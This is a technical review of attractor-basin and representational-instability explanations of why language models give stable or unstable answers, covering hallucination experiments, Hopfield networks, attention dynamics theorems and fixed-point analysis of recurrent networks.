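# Attractor basins and representational instability as explanations of how neural networks settle on answers

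## What the attractor and instability accounts say

The neural networks behind chatbots give the same answer to some questions every time, while their answers to others vary. Attractor accounts explain the difference with the mathematics of dynamical systems, which describes how quantities change step by step under a rule. They propose that a network's internal state moves towards one of several resting places, as a marble rolls to the bottom of whichever bowl it lands in, and that the resting place determines the answer. Neuroscientists have explained memory this way for more than forty years, but the application to language models is much newer.

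An experiment in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) shows the behavior these accounts try to explain. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, completed each of 61 prompts, mostly unfinished sentences, 20 times. It named Japan's currency correctly all 20 times. It got the capital of Ivory Coast right 8 times and wrong 7 times, and the other 5 completions fitted neither category. When given a sentence about the Battle of Thornfield in 1623, which never took place, it made up an account all 20 times.

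Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on rephrased questions from four benchmarks, after filtering out rephrasings that changed the meaning. The models used deterministic decoding, which removes random sampling. In the worst case, 47 per cent of the sets of equivalent questions drew conflicting answers. A few of these conflicts may reflect changes in meaning, since human annotators accepted 92 to 98 per cent of the rephrasings they checked, but stricter filtering did not change the conclusions. Average accuracy typically moved by 5 points or less, so an ordinary benchmark score would barely reflect the conflicts.

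Researchers make two claims about such results. The first is that an answer is stable because the network's hidden states (the numbers it holds while computing) lie in an attractor basin, a region from which all states move toward the same end. The second is that an answer is unstable because of representational instability, which means that the hidden states sit near the edge of a basin, shift with the wording, diverge between runs, or have no basin to enter. *Attractor Geometry of Transformer Memory* (Liang, Miikkulainen and Fiete, 2026) presents the strongest form of both claims. It describes learned facts as basins and argues that a model hallucinates (gives a fluent answer that is false or unsupported) when it never learned the fact and so has no basin for it.

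Other accounts use the same vocabulary but disagree. Akarlar treats hallucination as a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) also proposes basins for hallucination, but centres them on the average state a model reaches when the prompt contains almost no information, such as a single common word. The Battle of Thornfield therefore has three candidate explanations: no basin, a deep basin of fabrication, and a default basin for uninformative input. These are different predictions about where the hidden state goes, so the attractor explanation of hallucination is not yet a single hypothesis.

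### From prompt to token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each state, while Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096.

In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and then a small feedforward network, the MLP, transforms the state at each position separately. Each step adds its output to the existing state, so the update has the form h → h + Δ(h). The running total is called the residual stream.

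After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by a fixed matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The model then samples a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. If there are only two possible tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities at temperature 1 are 73 and 27 per cent. At 0.7, the value Akarlar used, they are 81 and 19 per cent, and as the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the first token approaches 100 per cent. An internally stable network can therefore still produce 8 right answers and 7 wrong ones if it gives two city names similar probabilities. Any account based on basins has to explain such results better than sampling does.

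### Attractors, basins and boundaries

The neuroscience review *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021) defines a dynamical system as a set of variables and the rules for how they change. The system's state is the values of those variables at one moment. An attractor is a minimal set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, a single state that the rules leave unchanged and that nearby states flow to, but attractors can also be loops or more complicated shapes. An attractor's basin is the set of all starting states that end at it, and basin boundaries separate neighbouring basins.

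The map x → tanh(2x) is a one-dimensional example. It doubles a number and then applies tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.1, repeated application gives 0.197, 0.375, 0.636, 0.854 and 0.936, and the sequence levels off near 0.9575. Starting from −0.1 gives the same values with minus signs, and the sequence levels off near −0.9575. Zero stays at zero. The map therefore has three fixed points, two of which are attractors. Every positive number lies in the basin of 0.9575, every negative number lies in the basin of −0.9575, and the boundary between the basins is 0.

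The slope of the map explains why zero does not attract. At zero the slope is 2, so a tiny displacement doubles at each step. At the two attractors it is about 0.17, so a small displacement shrinks to roughly a sixth of its size at each step. *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015) gives the general rule that a fixed point of a one-variable map is stable if the absolute slope there is below 1. When the slope at a central fixed point rises above 1, that point becomes unstable and two stable fixed points appear, one on each side of it.

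The attractor picture is appealing because it explains how the same disturbance can fade or reverse the outcome, depending on the state it acts on. If a state resting at 0.9575 is pushed down by 0.2, it falls to 0.7575, climbs back to 0.908 after one step and 0.948 after two, and soon returns to about where it began. The same push moves a state at 0.1 to −0.1, and it ends at the opposite attractor.

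The example is also a real, if minimal, neural network. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, designed a unit that feeds its output back to itself at every time step. With no input, and with its two control parameters at the edges of their ranges, the cell's update is exactly tanh(2x). One of those parameters sets the strength of the feedback. If it is above 1, the cell settles into one of two states and can stay there indefinitely; otherwise its state returns to zero and the memory is lost.

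For states with thousands of numbers, the slope is replaced by the Jacobian, a table of how a small change in each number of the state changes each number of the next state. At a fixed point, the stability rule applies to the Jacobian's eigenvalues (its stretching factors along certain special directions) instead of the slope. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, small disturbances eventually die out, though some may grow for a few steps first. A related property is contraction, which means that an update brings nearby states closer together.

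A map that contracts at a fixed rate throughout the space has a single fixed point, and every state flows there regardless of the prompt. Cherukuri and Varshney argue that contraction at every layer of a transformer would similarly collapse the outputs and destroy information, so they propose that it happens only in certain regions. A network with several basins must also expand somewhere between them, as tanh(2x) does around zero.

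A basin is hard to map in thousands of dimensions, so researchers use stand-ins. Cherukuri and Varshney define their basin as a ball, meaning all states within a chosen radius of a centre. In the tanh example, the basin of 0.9575 contains 400 and excludes −0.01, but a ball of radius 1 around 0.9575 misclassifies both points. Cherukuri and Varshney also require that trajectories entering the ball stay trapped there in later layers, and this requirement needs evidence much more than the ball does.

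### Depth, generation and text loops

To say that a language model has attractors, one has to say what counts as a step. The literature uses at least three kinds.

In depth dynamics, each layer is a step, and the state is the hidden state at one position during a single pass through the network. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) study the residual stream this way in *Transformer Dynamics*, though they acknowledge that transformers have no inherent dynamics in time as recurrent networks do. *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications* (Chytas and Singh, 2026) goes further and conjectures that the layers act as contractions that draw prompts on one subject towards an attractor for that subject. However, attractors are harder to define across depth because every layer has its own weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may be changed by the next. The process also stops after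 a few dozen layers, whether or not the state has settled. States near a boundary between basins take the longest to settle. For example, if tanh(2x) is applied repeatedly, a state that starts at 0.001 needs about seven steps just to reach 0.1.

In generation dynamics, each step adds one new token. The weights now stay the same from step to step, which is closer to the textbook setting. But each sampled token enters as a fresh input and the context keeps growing, so the system never runs undisturbed.

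In text-loop dynamics, the state is a whole text, and the model's output becomes its next input. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that a model's conversations with itself end in regions of a text-embedding space that are characteristic of that model. The paper calls these regions "attractor-like basins" and explicitly presents the term as an analogy. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) cautions that a cluster that looks stable in an undisturbed run may be an artifact of the sampling or the prompt template.

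A basin in one of these processes implies nothing about the others. In Akarlar's experiment, all 20 runs of the Ivory Coast prompt go through the same computation and hold the same hidden states until the model samples its first token. Akarlar found zero difference at that point between the output distributions of the runs that would turn out right and those that would turn out wrong. The runs separate only when sampling picks different tokens, so any basins across the layers cannot explain why one run named the right city and another did not. A basin in generation would not imply one across the layers either. Once a wrong city is in the text, the model may carry on with it just because the name is part of its input.

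Liang and colleagues switch from computation across layers to generation across tokens without comment. They first identify memorised facts with the fixed points of the composed layers, and call this framing exact. Their equation for the dynamics then describes how the state changes from one generated token to the next. Their account needs evidence about both processes, because evidence about how layers transform a state does not establish that the state converges over tokens.

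### What "unstable" can mean

Representational instability covers four conditions, and a study that detects one of them has not thereby detected the rest.

Instability can mean closeness to a boundary, as in the tanh example, where a small push would change the outcome. Akarlar places false-premise prompts near such a boundary, including one that begins by assuming the Amazon flows through Europe. Of 14 such prompts, 13 produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated completions in 20 tries. This suggests closeness to a boundary, but sampling also produces mixed completions whenever two continuations have similar probabilities. To show that a hidden state lies near a boundary, researchers have to move it slightly and check whether the outcome changes.

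Drift across rewordings is a matter of how far the hidden state moves when the question changes its form. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, scored 16 models for it with 4,411 facts and mathematics problems and 76,766 variants in other phrasings, formats, contexts and languages. They take the hidden state just before the answer begins and average it over the variants of each type. Next they remove whatever shift that type of variant causes in all the questions alike, and measure the distance that remains to the state for the original question. Dividing by the typical distance between two different questions of the same kind gives a drift d, which they combine across types of variant and over the last quarter of the layers. The stability score is

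1 / (1 + d).

A score near 1 means almost no drift. A score of 0.5 means that rewording a question moves its state as far as replacing it with a different question of the same kind. The formula doesn't refer to basins. A state could drift far within one basin without changing the answer, or cross into another basin after drifting only a short way.

A model's answer can also differ from what researchers read from its internal state. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on a counting task worded in five ways. The correct count was 10, and the outputs were 14, 8, 8, 10 and 10. The researchers could read 10 from the hidden state entering a late layer both under the wording that led to 14 and under one of the wordings that led to 10. The paper calls 14 an "attractor", meaning a number the model tends to produce, and makes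 no claim about converging trajectories.

The Ivory Coast prompt shows divergence between samples, which depends on the temperature and disappears under deterministic decoding. The conflicts that Faghih and colleagues counted persist under deterministic decoding because they come from the wording, so the two kinds of instability need separate measurements.

Liang and colleagues attribute hallucination to the absence of any basin. They estimate this absence by measuring the distance from a hidden state to the nearest "basin centre", an average of the states that known items produce. Distance from known centres is weak evidence of absence, since an attractor may lie where nobody has computed a centre. In their own experiment, 31 of 60 queries about unknown items ended up in another item's basin, so a query can evidently reach a basin even when its item has none.

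### Stable and wrong

None of these conditions, as defined, has much to do with truth. The completions about the Battle of Thornfield were all fabricated, yet they were as consistent as the ones about Japan's currency. On the mathematics problems that Shi and colleagues used, Gemma-3-1B answered 2.2 per cent correctly and had a stability score of 0.684, while Qwen2.5-32B answered 75.6 per cent correctly and had a lower stability score of 0.565.

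*Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models* (2026) reports a cruder case, in which BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, repeatedly rewrote a sentence one token at a time. The process got stuck on some sentences for long stretches, including one that falsely announced a judge's death. The procedure checked only how well each word fitted its neighbours, and the words in that sentence fitted well.

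A model can also answer most questions correctly while being sensitive to their wording. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) describes a medical model that changed 74 per cent of its predictions when the questions were reworded, but still reached an accuracy of 78.7 per cent.

An attractor account has to allow for stable wrong answers, and in principle it can. In a Hopfield network, the classic attractor model of memory, the patterns stored in the weights become attractors whether or not they describe anything real. Defining one basin for right answers and another for wrong ones is a problem because the network's dynamics operate without information about which answers are correct. Wrong answers may share a basin, but a study needs the same evidence to show this as it would for any other basin.

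### Four tests for a claimed basin

What would that evidence look like? Khona and Fiete list the criteria that neuroscientists use for attractors in brains, and these adapt fairly well.

If a network's state sits in an attractor basin, it should return after a small disturbance. Khona and Fiete describe experiments that disturbed neurons in one region of the mouse brain while the animal held a choice in mind for about a second. The activity either returned to its earlier state or jumped to the state for the other choice, and after a jump the mouse made the wrong move. But Khona and Fiete warn that return is necessary, not sufficient, evidence of an attractor. A one-way projection can erase a disturbance without recurrent dynamics. For example, a step that sends (x, y) to (x, 0) removes any error in y at once, without choosing between outcomes. The warning applies fully to transformers, because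 a pass through their layers runs strictly one way. A disturbance may also leave the output unchanged, even if no later layer reverses it, because the state sits on an activation plateau, a region where small changes have little effect downstream.

On the attractor account, different starting points should converge. Chytas and Singh report that questions about Gandalf and about Mount Doom, which share hardly any words, reach nearly the same place by layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B. This is the right kind of evidence, but any network that registers the topic of a question will group questions by topic, with or without attractors. Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the numbers in the residual stream grow in magnitude over the layers, so comparing distances at different layers requires a common scale.

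If a network has attractor basins, it should be possible to locate a boundary between them. One way is to move a hidden state in small steps from one supposed basin towards another and record where the answer flips. The answer must flip somewhere if the two ends give different answers, since any system that sorts inputs into categories has a dividing line. At a basin boundary, two states just either side of the line also move apart as the network updates them, as 0.001 and −0.001 do when tanh(2x) is applied repeatedly.

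Finally, the basin should predict the answer better than the model's output confidence does, and confidence is already a fairly good predictor. In the medical study, output entropy (how evenly the model spreads its probability) on a single wording predicted which of a fine-tuned version's answers would flip under rewording, with an AUROC of 0.823. This means that, given one answer that flips and one that does not, entropy ranks the pair correctly about 82 per cent of the time. Entropy over next tokens is a rough measure of confidence, because many different continuations can express the same answer. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) add up the probabilities of all the continuations that express an answer and call that set an "answer basin", but their use of the term does not involve attraction.

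Liang and colleagues compared entropy with distance to the nearest centre on 196 ordinary factual questions. Distance separated correct recall from hallucination with an AUROC of 1.000, against 0.622 for entropy. This is strong evidence that hidden states are a useful source of information, but weaker evidence for attractors, because distance to a centre measures resemblance to known cases, and a hidden state can resemble a known case without anything having pulled it there.

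## Mathematical results on when a network must settle

For a few kinds of network, mathematicians have proved attraction, so researchers don't have to infer it from measurements. *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982) gave the proof that later work on memory networks builds on.

### Energy in a Hopfield network

A Hopfield network consists of units that are either on or off, written here as 1 and −1. W_ij is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i. Connections are symmetric, so W_ij = W_ji, and no unit connects to itself. At each step, one randomly chosen unit adds up the states of the others, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to the chosen unit. If the total is positive, the chosen unit becomes 1, and if it is negative, the unit becomes −1. The other units stay as they are.

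Hopfield assigned every state s of the network a single number, its energy:

E(s) = −½ Σ W_ij s_i s_j

Suppose that unit i receives the total input h_i and changes by Δs_i. Because the connections are symmetric, the energy changes by −Δs_i h_i. A unit only changes towards the sign of its input, so whenever it changes, Δs_i and h_i have the same sign and the energy falls. The network has a finite number of states, so its energy cannot keep falling forever, and the network must eventually reach a state that no single update alters.

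A four-unit network illustrates the proof. Setting W = xxᵀ − I, where I is the identity matrix, stores a pattern x. Two units then have a connection of 1 if they agree in the pattern and −1 if they disagree. If the stored pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1), flipping its first entry gives a starting state of (−1, 1, −1, −1). The first unit's connections to the others are 1, −1 and −1, so its input is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and it switches to 1. This update restores the pattern and lowers the energy from 0 to −6. The random update order makes no difference here, since none of the other three units would change if updated first.

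When two entries are wrong, the outcome depends on which unit updates first. The state lies halfway between x and its mirror image −x, at an energy of 2, and the first unit to update will flip. The network then restores x if that unit was wrong and ends at −x if it was right. Of the 16 possible states, 5 always end at x, 5 always end at −x, and the other 6, which form the basin boundary, can end at either.

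The proof requires both symmetric connections and updating one unit at a time. If one unit copies a second while the second takes the opposite value to the first, their connections are not symmetric, and the pair cycles through its four states forever. Two units that copy each other do have symmetric connections, but if they start at (1, −1) and update at the same time, they swap values forever. A transformer layer updates all positions at once, and its weights need not be symmetric. Networks that break these conditions may still settle. When Hopfield simulated 30 units with random asymmetric connections, the most common result was a stable state, though some runs fell into short cycles and others wandered within a small region.

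### Stable states that nobody stored

The energy argument shows that a network must stop, but not which state it stops in. For example, the mirror image −x of a stored pattern x is also a stable state, even though it was not stored.

A network stores several patterns as the sum of their matrices. When the network is in one of the stored patterns, part of each unit's input supports that pattern, and the rest comes from the other patterns and acts like noise. For 100 units and 10 random patterns, Hopfield calculated that this noise had a 0.9 per cent chance of flipping any given unit, which would leave about 40 per cent of the patterns perfectly stable. In the simulation, 60 per cent were stable. With 5 patterns, nearly all were stable, and with 15, about half changed into quite different patterns.

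Hopfield put the limit at roughly 0.15 stored patterns per unit. *Mixed memories in Hopfield networks* (Gayrard, 2025) recounts a later calculation that refined it to 0.138. *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability* (2025) describes how the network fails suddenly above that limit, when nearly all the stored attractors disappear and spurious attractors, which are stable states that nobody stored, replace them.

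Spurious attractors also exist well below the limit. Hopfield stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network from random states. About 85 per cent of the runs ended at a stored pattern or its mirror image, and 10 per cent ended at stable states with no obvious meaning.

Many spurious attractors are mixtures of stored patterns. A mixture of three random patterns, for example, can give each unit the value that at least two of them share, so that it agrees with each pattern in about 75 per cent of the units. Gayrard proved that mixtures like this one are fixed points in large networks that do not store too many patterns, and that the same holds in two newer versions of the network with much larger capacities. The number of three-pattern mixtures grows with the cube of the number of patterns, so mixtures can far outnumber stored patterns. In the classical network the mixtures have higher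 energy than the stored patterns, but a network whose updates never raise the energy cannot leave them. When the number of patterns is large, the network also has stable states that resemble none of them, according to the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019).

A spurious attractor can be useful, though. If the stored patterns are variations on a common prototype, the network may settle on the prototype. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, found something similar in image generators. Generators trained on few images reproduced them, while those trained on many produced new ones. With training sets of intermediate size, the generators repeatedly produced some images that were not in the training data, which Pham interprets as spurious attractors and an early sign of generalisation.

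A mixture could model a confident false answer, because it blends real memories and the network returns to it after a small disturbance. This account is hard to reconcile with the proposal by Liang and colleagues that a language model hallucinates when it has no basin to enter. Every run of a Hopfield network ends at some stable state, even when the query is about something the network never stored. The "no basin" explanation is therefore possible only if language models differ from Hopfield networks in this respect.

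### Attention as one retrieval step

The link between Hopfield networks and transformers comes from Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, who replaced the on/off units with continuous numbers. Their stored patterns are the columns of a matrix X, the state is a vector ξ, and the update is

ξ_new = X softmax(β Xᵀξ)

The update takes the dot product of the state with each stored pattern to measure their similarity. It then scales the results by β, turns them into weights that add up to 1, and replaces the state with the weighted average of the patterns. This network also has an energy function, and the energy converges under repeated updates. The state is certain to converge too if the energy has finitely many stationary points.

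In the smallest case, the stored patterns are the numbers 1 and −1, and the update reduces to tanh(βξ). With β = 2, this is the map tanh(2x) from the previous section, which has two attractors. If β is 1 or less, the only fixed point is 0, the average of the two patterns. The same stored patterns can therefore produce one basin or two, depending on β. Ramsauer and colleagues proved the more general result that a pattern well separated from the rest has its own fixed point nearby, a group of similar patterns shares one near the group's average, and if no pattern stands out, every state goes to a point near the overall average.

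β also affects the speed. Starting from 0.5, one update reaches 0.76 when β is 2 and 0.9999 when β is 10. More generally, the distance to the fixed point after one update is exponentially small in the pattern's separation from the others. This result matters for transformers because they apply each layer only once.

An attention head multiplies every token's hidden state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares a token's query with all the keys, applies softmax with a scaling of 1/√d, where d is the dimension of a key, and returns the weighted average of the values. If the query is the state ξ, the keys are the stored patterns and β is 1/√d, then the attention weights are exactly the weights in the Hopfield update. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) states that the whole step matches only if there is a single head and the learned matrices are all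 the identity.

In a real transformer, the equivalence ends after that one step. A second retrieval step would compare the averaged pattern with the same patterns again. A transformer instead averages values produced by a different matrix, combines the results of many heads, adds them to the residual stream and applies an MLP. The next layer makes new queries and keys with new matrices. The convergence theorem does not cover this sequence, but the one-step result can still describe a single head if its keys are well enough separated.

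In standard attention, the stored patterns in this correspondence are the keys of the current prompt. The equivalence therefore describes how a model looks up something earlier in the text, but doesn't explain how it recalls from its training that Japan's currency is the yen. Ramsauer and colleagues also designed layers that hold learned, permanent patterns.

### Clustering in idealised self-attention

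Other mathematicians have studied attention that runs indefinitely, using simplified models where the tokens are particles that pull on one another and depth is continuous time. In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics* (2023), Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues studied attention with a single head, the same matrices at every layer, and no MLPs or normalisation. Tokens in this model usually grow without limit, so the main theorems describe their positions after rescaling. If the value matrix is the identity and the query and key matrices meet a positivity condition, the tokens approach the boundary of a convex polytope (a many-sided solid). They almost always end at its corners, which are far fewer than the tokens. For a more realistic class of value matrices, the tokens gather on at most three parallel planes.

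The same researchers then added a simple form of normalisation in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023) by confining the tokens to the surface of a sphere. For most of their results, they set all three matrices to the identity. Rigollet, one of the group, gives the central theorem in *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025): in three or more dimensions, almost every starting arrangement of tokens converges to a single point. The proof again uses an energy function. It shows that every arrangement at which the tokens could come to rest, apart from complete agreement, is unstable, because a small push in some direction makes them leave it. The tokens converge exponentially fast if they all start within one hemisphere, as random tokens do when the space has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens.

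A transformer that reached this limit would be useless, since every token of the prompt would have the same hidden state. In simulations, Geshkovski and colleagues observe that tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge much more slowly. *Anti Mode-Collapse in Mean-Field Transformer via Auxiliary Variables* (2026) proves a version of this for tokens that start in well-separated clusters when β is large. Each cluster first contracts, and two clusters merge after a time of order e^(βδ), where δ is the initial angular gap between them, so doubling β roughly squares the merging time.

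Geshkovski and colleagues also looked for clustering in a trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same weights in every layer. They fed it one paragraph from Wikipedia and measured how closely the tokens' states pointed in the same direction. The states became more alike through all 24 layers, and even more alike when the researchers ran the model for 48. The test used only one prompt, and the model's shared weights satisfy the theory's least realistic assumption. The theory of the two timescales is even narrower, because earlier results of this kind required all three matrices to be multiples of the identity, according to *A multiscale analysis of mean-field transformers in the moderate interaction regime* (2025).

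Even if the assumptions held, the theorems would not establish the attractor account, because they show that the tokens within a prompt approach one another, whereas the account requires different prompts with the same answer to approach one another. When all three matrices are the identity, the model's dynamics are the same in every direction, so rotating all the starting tokens by one degree rotates the endpoint by one degree. Two slightly different prompts can therefore end at two slightly different points, and further processing never removes the difference. A memory that corrects errors would have to discard such differences. Geshkovski and colleagues see this dependence on the starting tokens as a strength, because it lets the clusters carry information about the context.

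### Contraction, rotation and chaos

Fein-Ashley (2025), in *Flowing Through Layers*, offers a theorem about differences between starting states. It treats the layers as small steps of a differential equation,

x_(n+1) = x_n + f(x_n)/N

where N is the number of layers and f is the same in all of them. The condition for contraction is that, for any two states x and y,

⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≤ λ‖x − y‖², with λ below 0

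The left side measures whether f moves the two states apart or together, so a negative λ means f always moves them together. Fein-Ashley concludes that the distance between any two trajectories at the end of the network is at most e^λ times the distance at the start. If λ is −1, for instance, at most 37 per cent of the original distance remains. Adding layers does not improve this guarantee, because each step becomes smaller as N grows.

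The continuous version of the theorem is sound, but the layered version needs a further condition. Suppose f pulls states inward at rate 1 while rotating them at rate 3, which satisfies the inequality with λ = −1. After 28 layers, 43 per cent of the original distance between two states remains, which is more than the stated bound allows. With only two layers, the distance grows by a factor of 2.5. The bound holds for small steps if L² is less than 2λ², where L is the largest factor by which f can stretch a distance. A step smaller than 2|λ|/L² is enough for contraction at some slower rate. Standard transformers do not divide their updates by N. If the f in this example were added in full, distances would triple at every layer.

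A network that contracted everywhere also could not have separate basins, as the previous section explained. Fein-Ashley tested the convergence rate on a synthetic linear system, so the test does not show whether trained layers contract. Researchers have since measured the Jacobians of trained layers, and a later section covers the results.

Rotation disrupts settling more in the attention models. Mireles James (2026) explains in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems* that simplified self-attention settles because of a symmetry. For tokens on a sphere, the query and key matrices must combine into a symmetric matrix, and the value matrix must equal that matrix. An energy function then exists, and every trajectory comes to rest. Training imposes neither requirement, and unconstrained matrices will almost never meet them.

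Mireles James studied three tokens on a circle without the symmetry, and proved that if the value matrix has a rotating part, three tokens that coincide travel round the circle together for ever. Mireles James also found when nearby states converge to this loop. In one example, each trip round the circle shrinks small differences between the tokens to 58 per cent of their size. The tokens cluster, as expected from the earlier theorems, but the cluster never comes to rest, so the state at the output would depend on how many layers the network had.

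After a slight change to the value matrix, the loop repels nearby states instead. Simulations of this system suggest chaos, in which tiny differences between starting states grow until the trajectories are unrelated. At β = 1.25, the separation grew at an average rate of about 0.11 per unit of time, which doubles a small difference roughly every six units. Mireles James then coupled 20 such groups into a system of 60 tokens and computed 40 of its growth rates (Lyapunov exponents), 26 of which were above 0.01. These results are numerical evidence, not a proof of chaos. Mireles James also chose the matrices by hand and kept them constant, so the work gives little evidence of how often trained models behave this way. It does show that attention alone does not force a network to settle.

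### The objection from differing layers and finite depth

Nearly all of these results assume that the same rule applies at every step. Standard transformers violate this assumption, and the main formal objection to attractors across depth starts from this fact.

A transformer with 28 layers applies 28 different updates, so it has no single update rule whose fixed points could be studied. Liang and colleagues get around this by composing all the layers into a single map and looking for its fixed points, which are states that running all the layers again would leave unchanged. These points are mathematically well defined, but they are irrelevant to the computation of an ordinary transformer, which runs its layers once and never feeds its last hidden state back into the first layer.

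The long-run limit is undefined too, because the process ends at layer 28. We could define a limit by imagining extra layers, but it would depend on what those layers do. If they change nothing, every final state is a fixed point. If they shrink everything towards zero, all prompts share one attractor. The actual model gives the same answers in both cases, so we cannot use its behavior to determine which limit is right. The first half of the objection does not apply to models that reuse their weights, such as ALBERT and the recurrent and looped networks of the next section, and the second half does not apply to them if they run for long enough.

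In *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, Kan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied the realistic case of separate weights in each layer and a fixed depth, where they could prove only upper bounds on the size of hidden states. The bound grows exponentially with depth in the common design that normalises the input to each attention and MLP step, even when training penalises large weights. It grows only linearly in a newer design, used in Google's Gemma 3, that also normalises the output. Neither bound implies that the states converge. In their formulation, the network is also evaluated only on its last hidden state during training, so a trained model might reach its answer early and stay there, or take an indirect path and reach it only at the end.

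### Attraction in finite time

Defenders of the attractor account can reply by defining a basin over a finite range of layers instead of in the limit. A region of hidden states at layer a acts as a basin if the layers from a to a later layer b bring its states closer together, while states in a neighbouring region end up elsewhere. No state has to stay fixed, and the layers do not have to be alike.

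A network whose layers alternate between tanh(2x) and tanh(3x) shows that this is possible. The two maps have different attractors, near 0.958 and 0.995, so the only state that both leave unchanged is 0. Yet after four layers, a starting state of 0.3 reaches 0.9934 and one of 0.5 reaches 0.9938. The distance between them falls from 0.2 to 0.0004, although the first layer increases it slightly. Negative starting states end near −0.99. The network has no attractor in the textbook sense, except any we might create by extending it, but it sorts its inputs into two groups and removes small errors within each.

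For small disturbances, the test uses the product of the Jacobians of layers a to b. If the product's largest stretching factor is below 1, every small disturbance is smaller after layer b than before layer a. The measurement has to allow for growth in the hidden states. For example, two states of length 10 that are 1 unit apart may later have length 100 and be 2 units apart. The gap has doubled, but it has fallen from 10 to 2 per cent of the states' length. The relative gap is usually the better measure, because normalisation removes most of the difference in scale before the next step uses the state.

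The results on long-lived clusters in idealised attention come closest to proving that such temporary attraction occurs in transformers. There too, the useful behavior comes before the limit, which is why Rigollet calls the arrangements with several clusters desirable. But the proofs still assume an unchanging rule, so they make the reply plausible but don't establish it for a standard model.

Finite-time attraction, the weaker notion, still makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. A small disturbance to a hidden state should shrink in the later layers, and an early disturbance should shrink more than a late one because more layers remain to correct it. In the alternating network, a gap of 0.2 shrinks to 0.0004 if four layers follow, but only to about 0.014 if it arises just before the last layer. On an activation plateau without attraction, the disturbance would persist in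 the hidden states. Finite-time attraction also predicts that the hidden states for different wordings of a question will move closer together over the layers if the wordings lead to the same answer, and that a disturbance that crosses a boundary will grow.

A prediction that a network's states will contract, or move closer together, between two layers does not imply that its answer would stay the same if the network had an extra layer. Researchers also choose the two layers, the region of states and the measure of distance. With enough choices, they could find contraction in almost any network, so the prediction is only informative if they fix those choices before looking at the result.

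## Networks that apply the same map repeatedly

Some trained networks apply the same weights at every step, so researchers can run them for any number of steps, look for states that stop changing, and check whether nearby states return to them. Researchers have done this with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, and more recently with language models that pass a hidden state through the same layers many times.

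### How researchers find fixed points

The simplest way to find an attractor is to run the network until its state stops moving. But this misses the fixed points on the boundaries between basins, which repel nearby states. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, got round the problem by searching for states where the network moves slowly. If F(x) is the network's velocity at state x, they define

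q(x) = ½|F(x)|²

This quantity is zero at every fixed point, stable or unstable, and positive everywhere else. Sussillo and Barak start from many states that the network passes through while it works, and lower q from each one with a standard optimisation method. For the map tanh(2x), the velocity is the change in one step, tanh(2x) − x. Applying the map repeatedly from 0.1 leads up to the attractor at 0.9575, whereas lowering q from 0.1 leads down to the boundary at 0.

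Computing the Jacobian at each point then shows which directions attract and which repel. The search sometimes ends at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. The network's state can stay near a slow point for many steps before moving away, so in a short run a slow point can be mistaken for an attractor.

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units with three inputs and three outputs. Each input occasionally sent a brief pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold the sign of the latest pulse until the next one arrived. The network therefore had eight combinations of signs to remember. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination. Another 16 were saddles that attracted in 999 directions and repelled in one. The last two each repelled in four directions and had no obvious function.

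The saddles controlled the switch from one memory to another. As Sussillo and Barak strengthened a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over to the new memory. The training specified only the outputs, so nobody designed these attractors or the boundaries between them.

Some trained networks do not settle, though. Sussillo and Barak also trained a 200-unit network to produce a wave at any of 51 frequencies. For each frequency, they found a fixed point with two repelling directions. The state circled that point without coming to rest on it, and the output was still a regular wave.

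### A line of fixed points

Attractors can also support a decision without forming a separate basin for each answer. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained four kinds of recurrent network on three collections of reviews and found much the same mechanism in all of them.

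The main example was an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, trained on Yelp reviews. The search found about 500 approximate fixed points along a curve. With no input, the network settled near this curve within a few steps from every starting state tested. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The output layer read the state's position along the curve, so the network was keeping a running total of the evidence.

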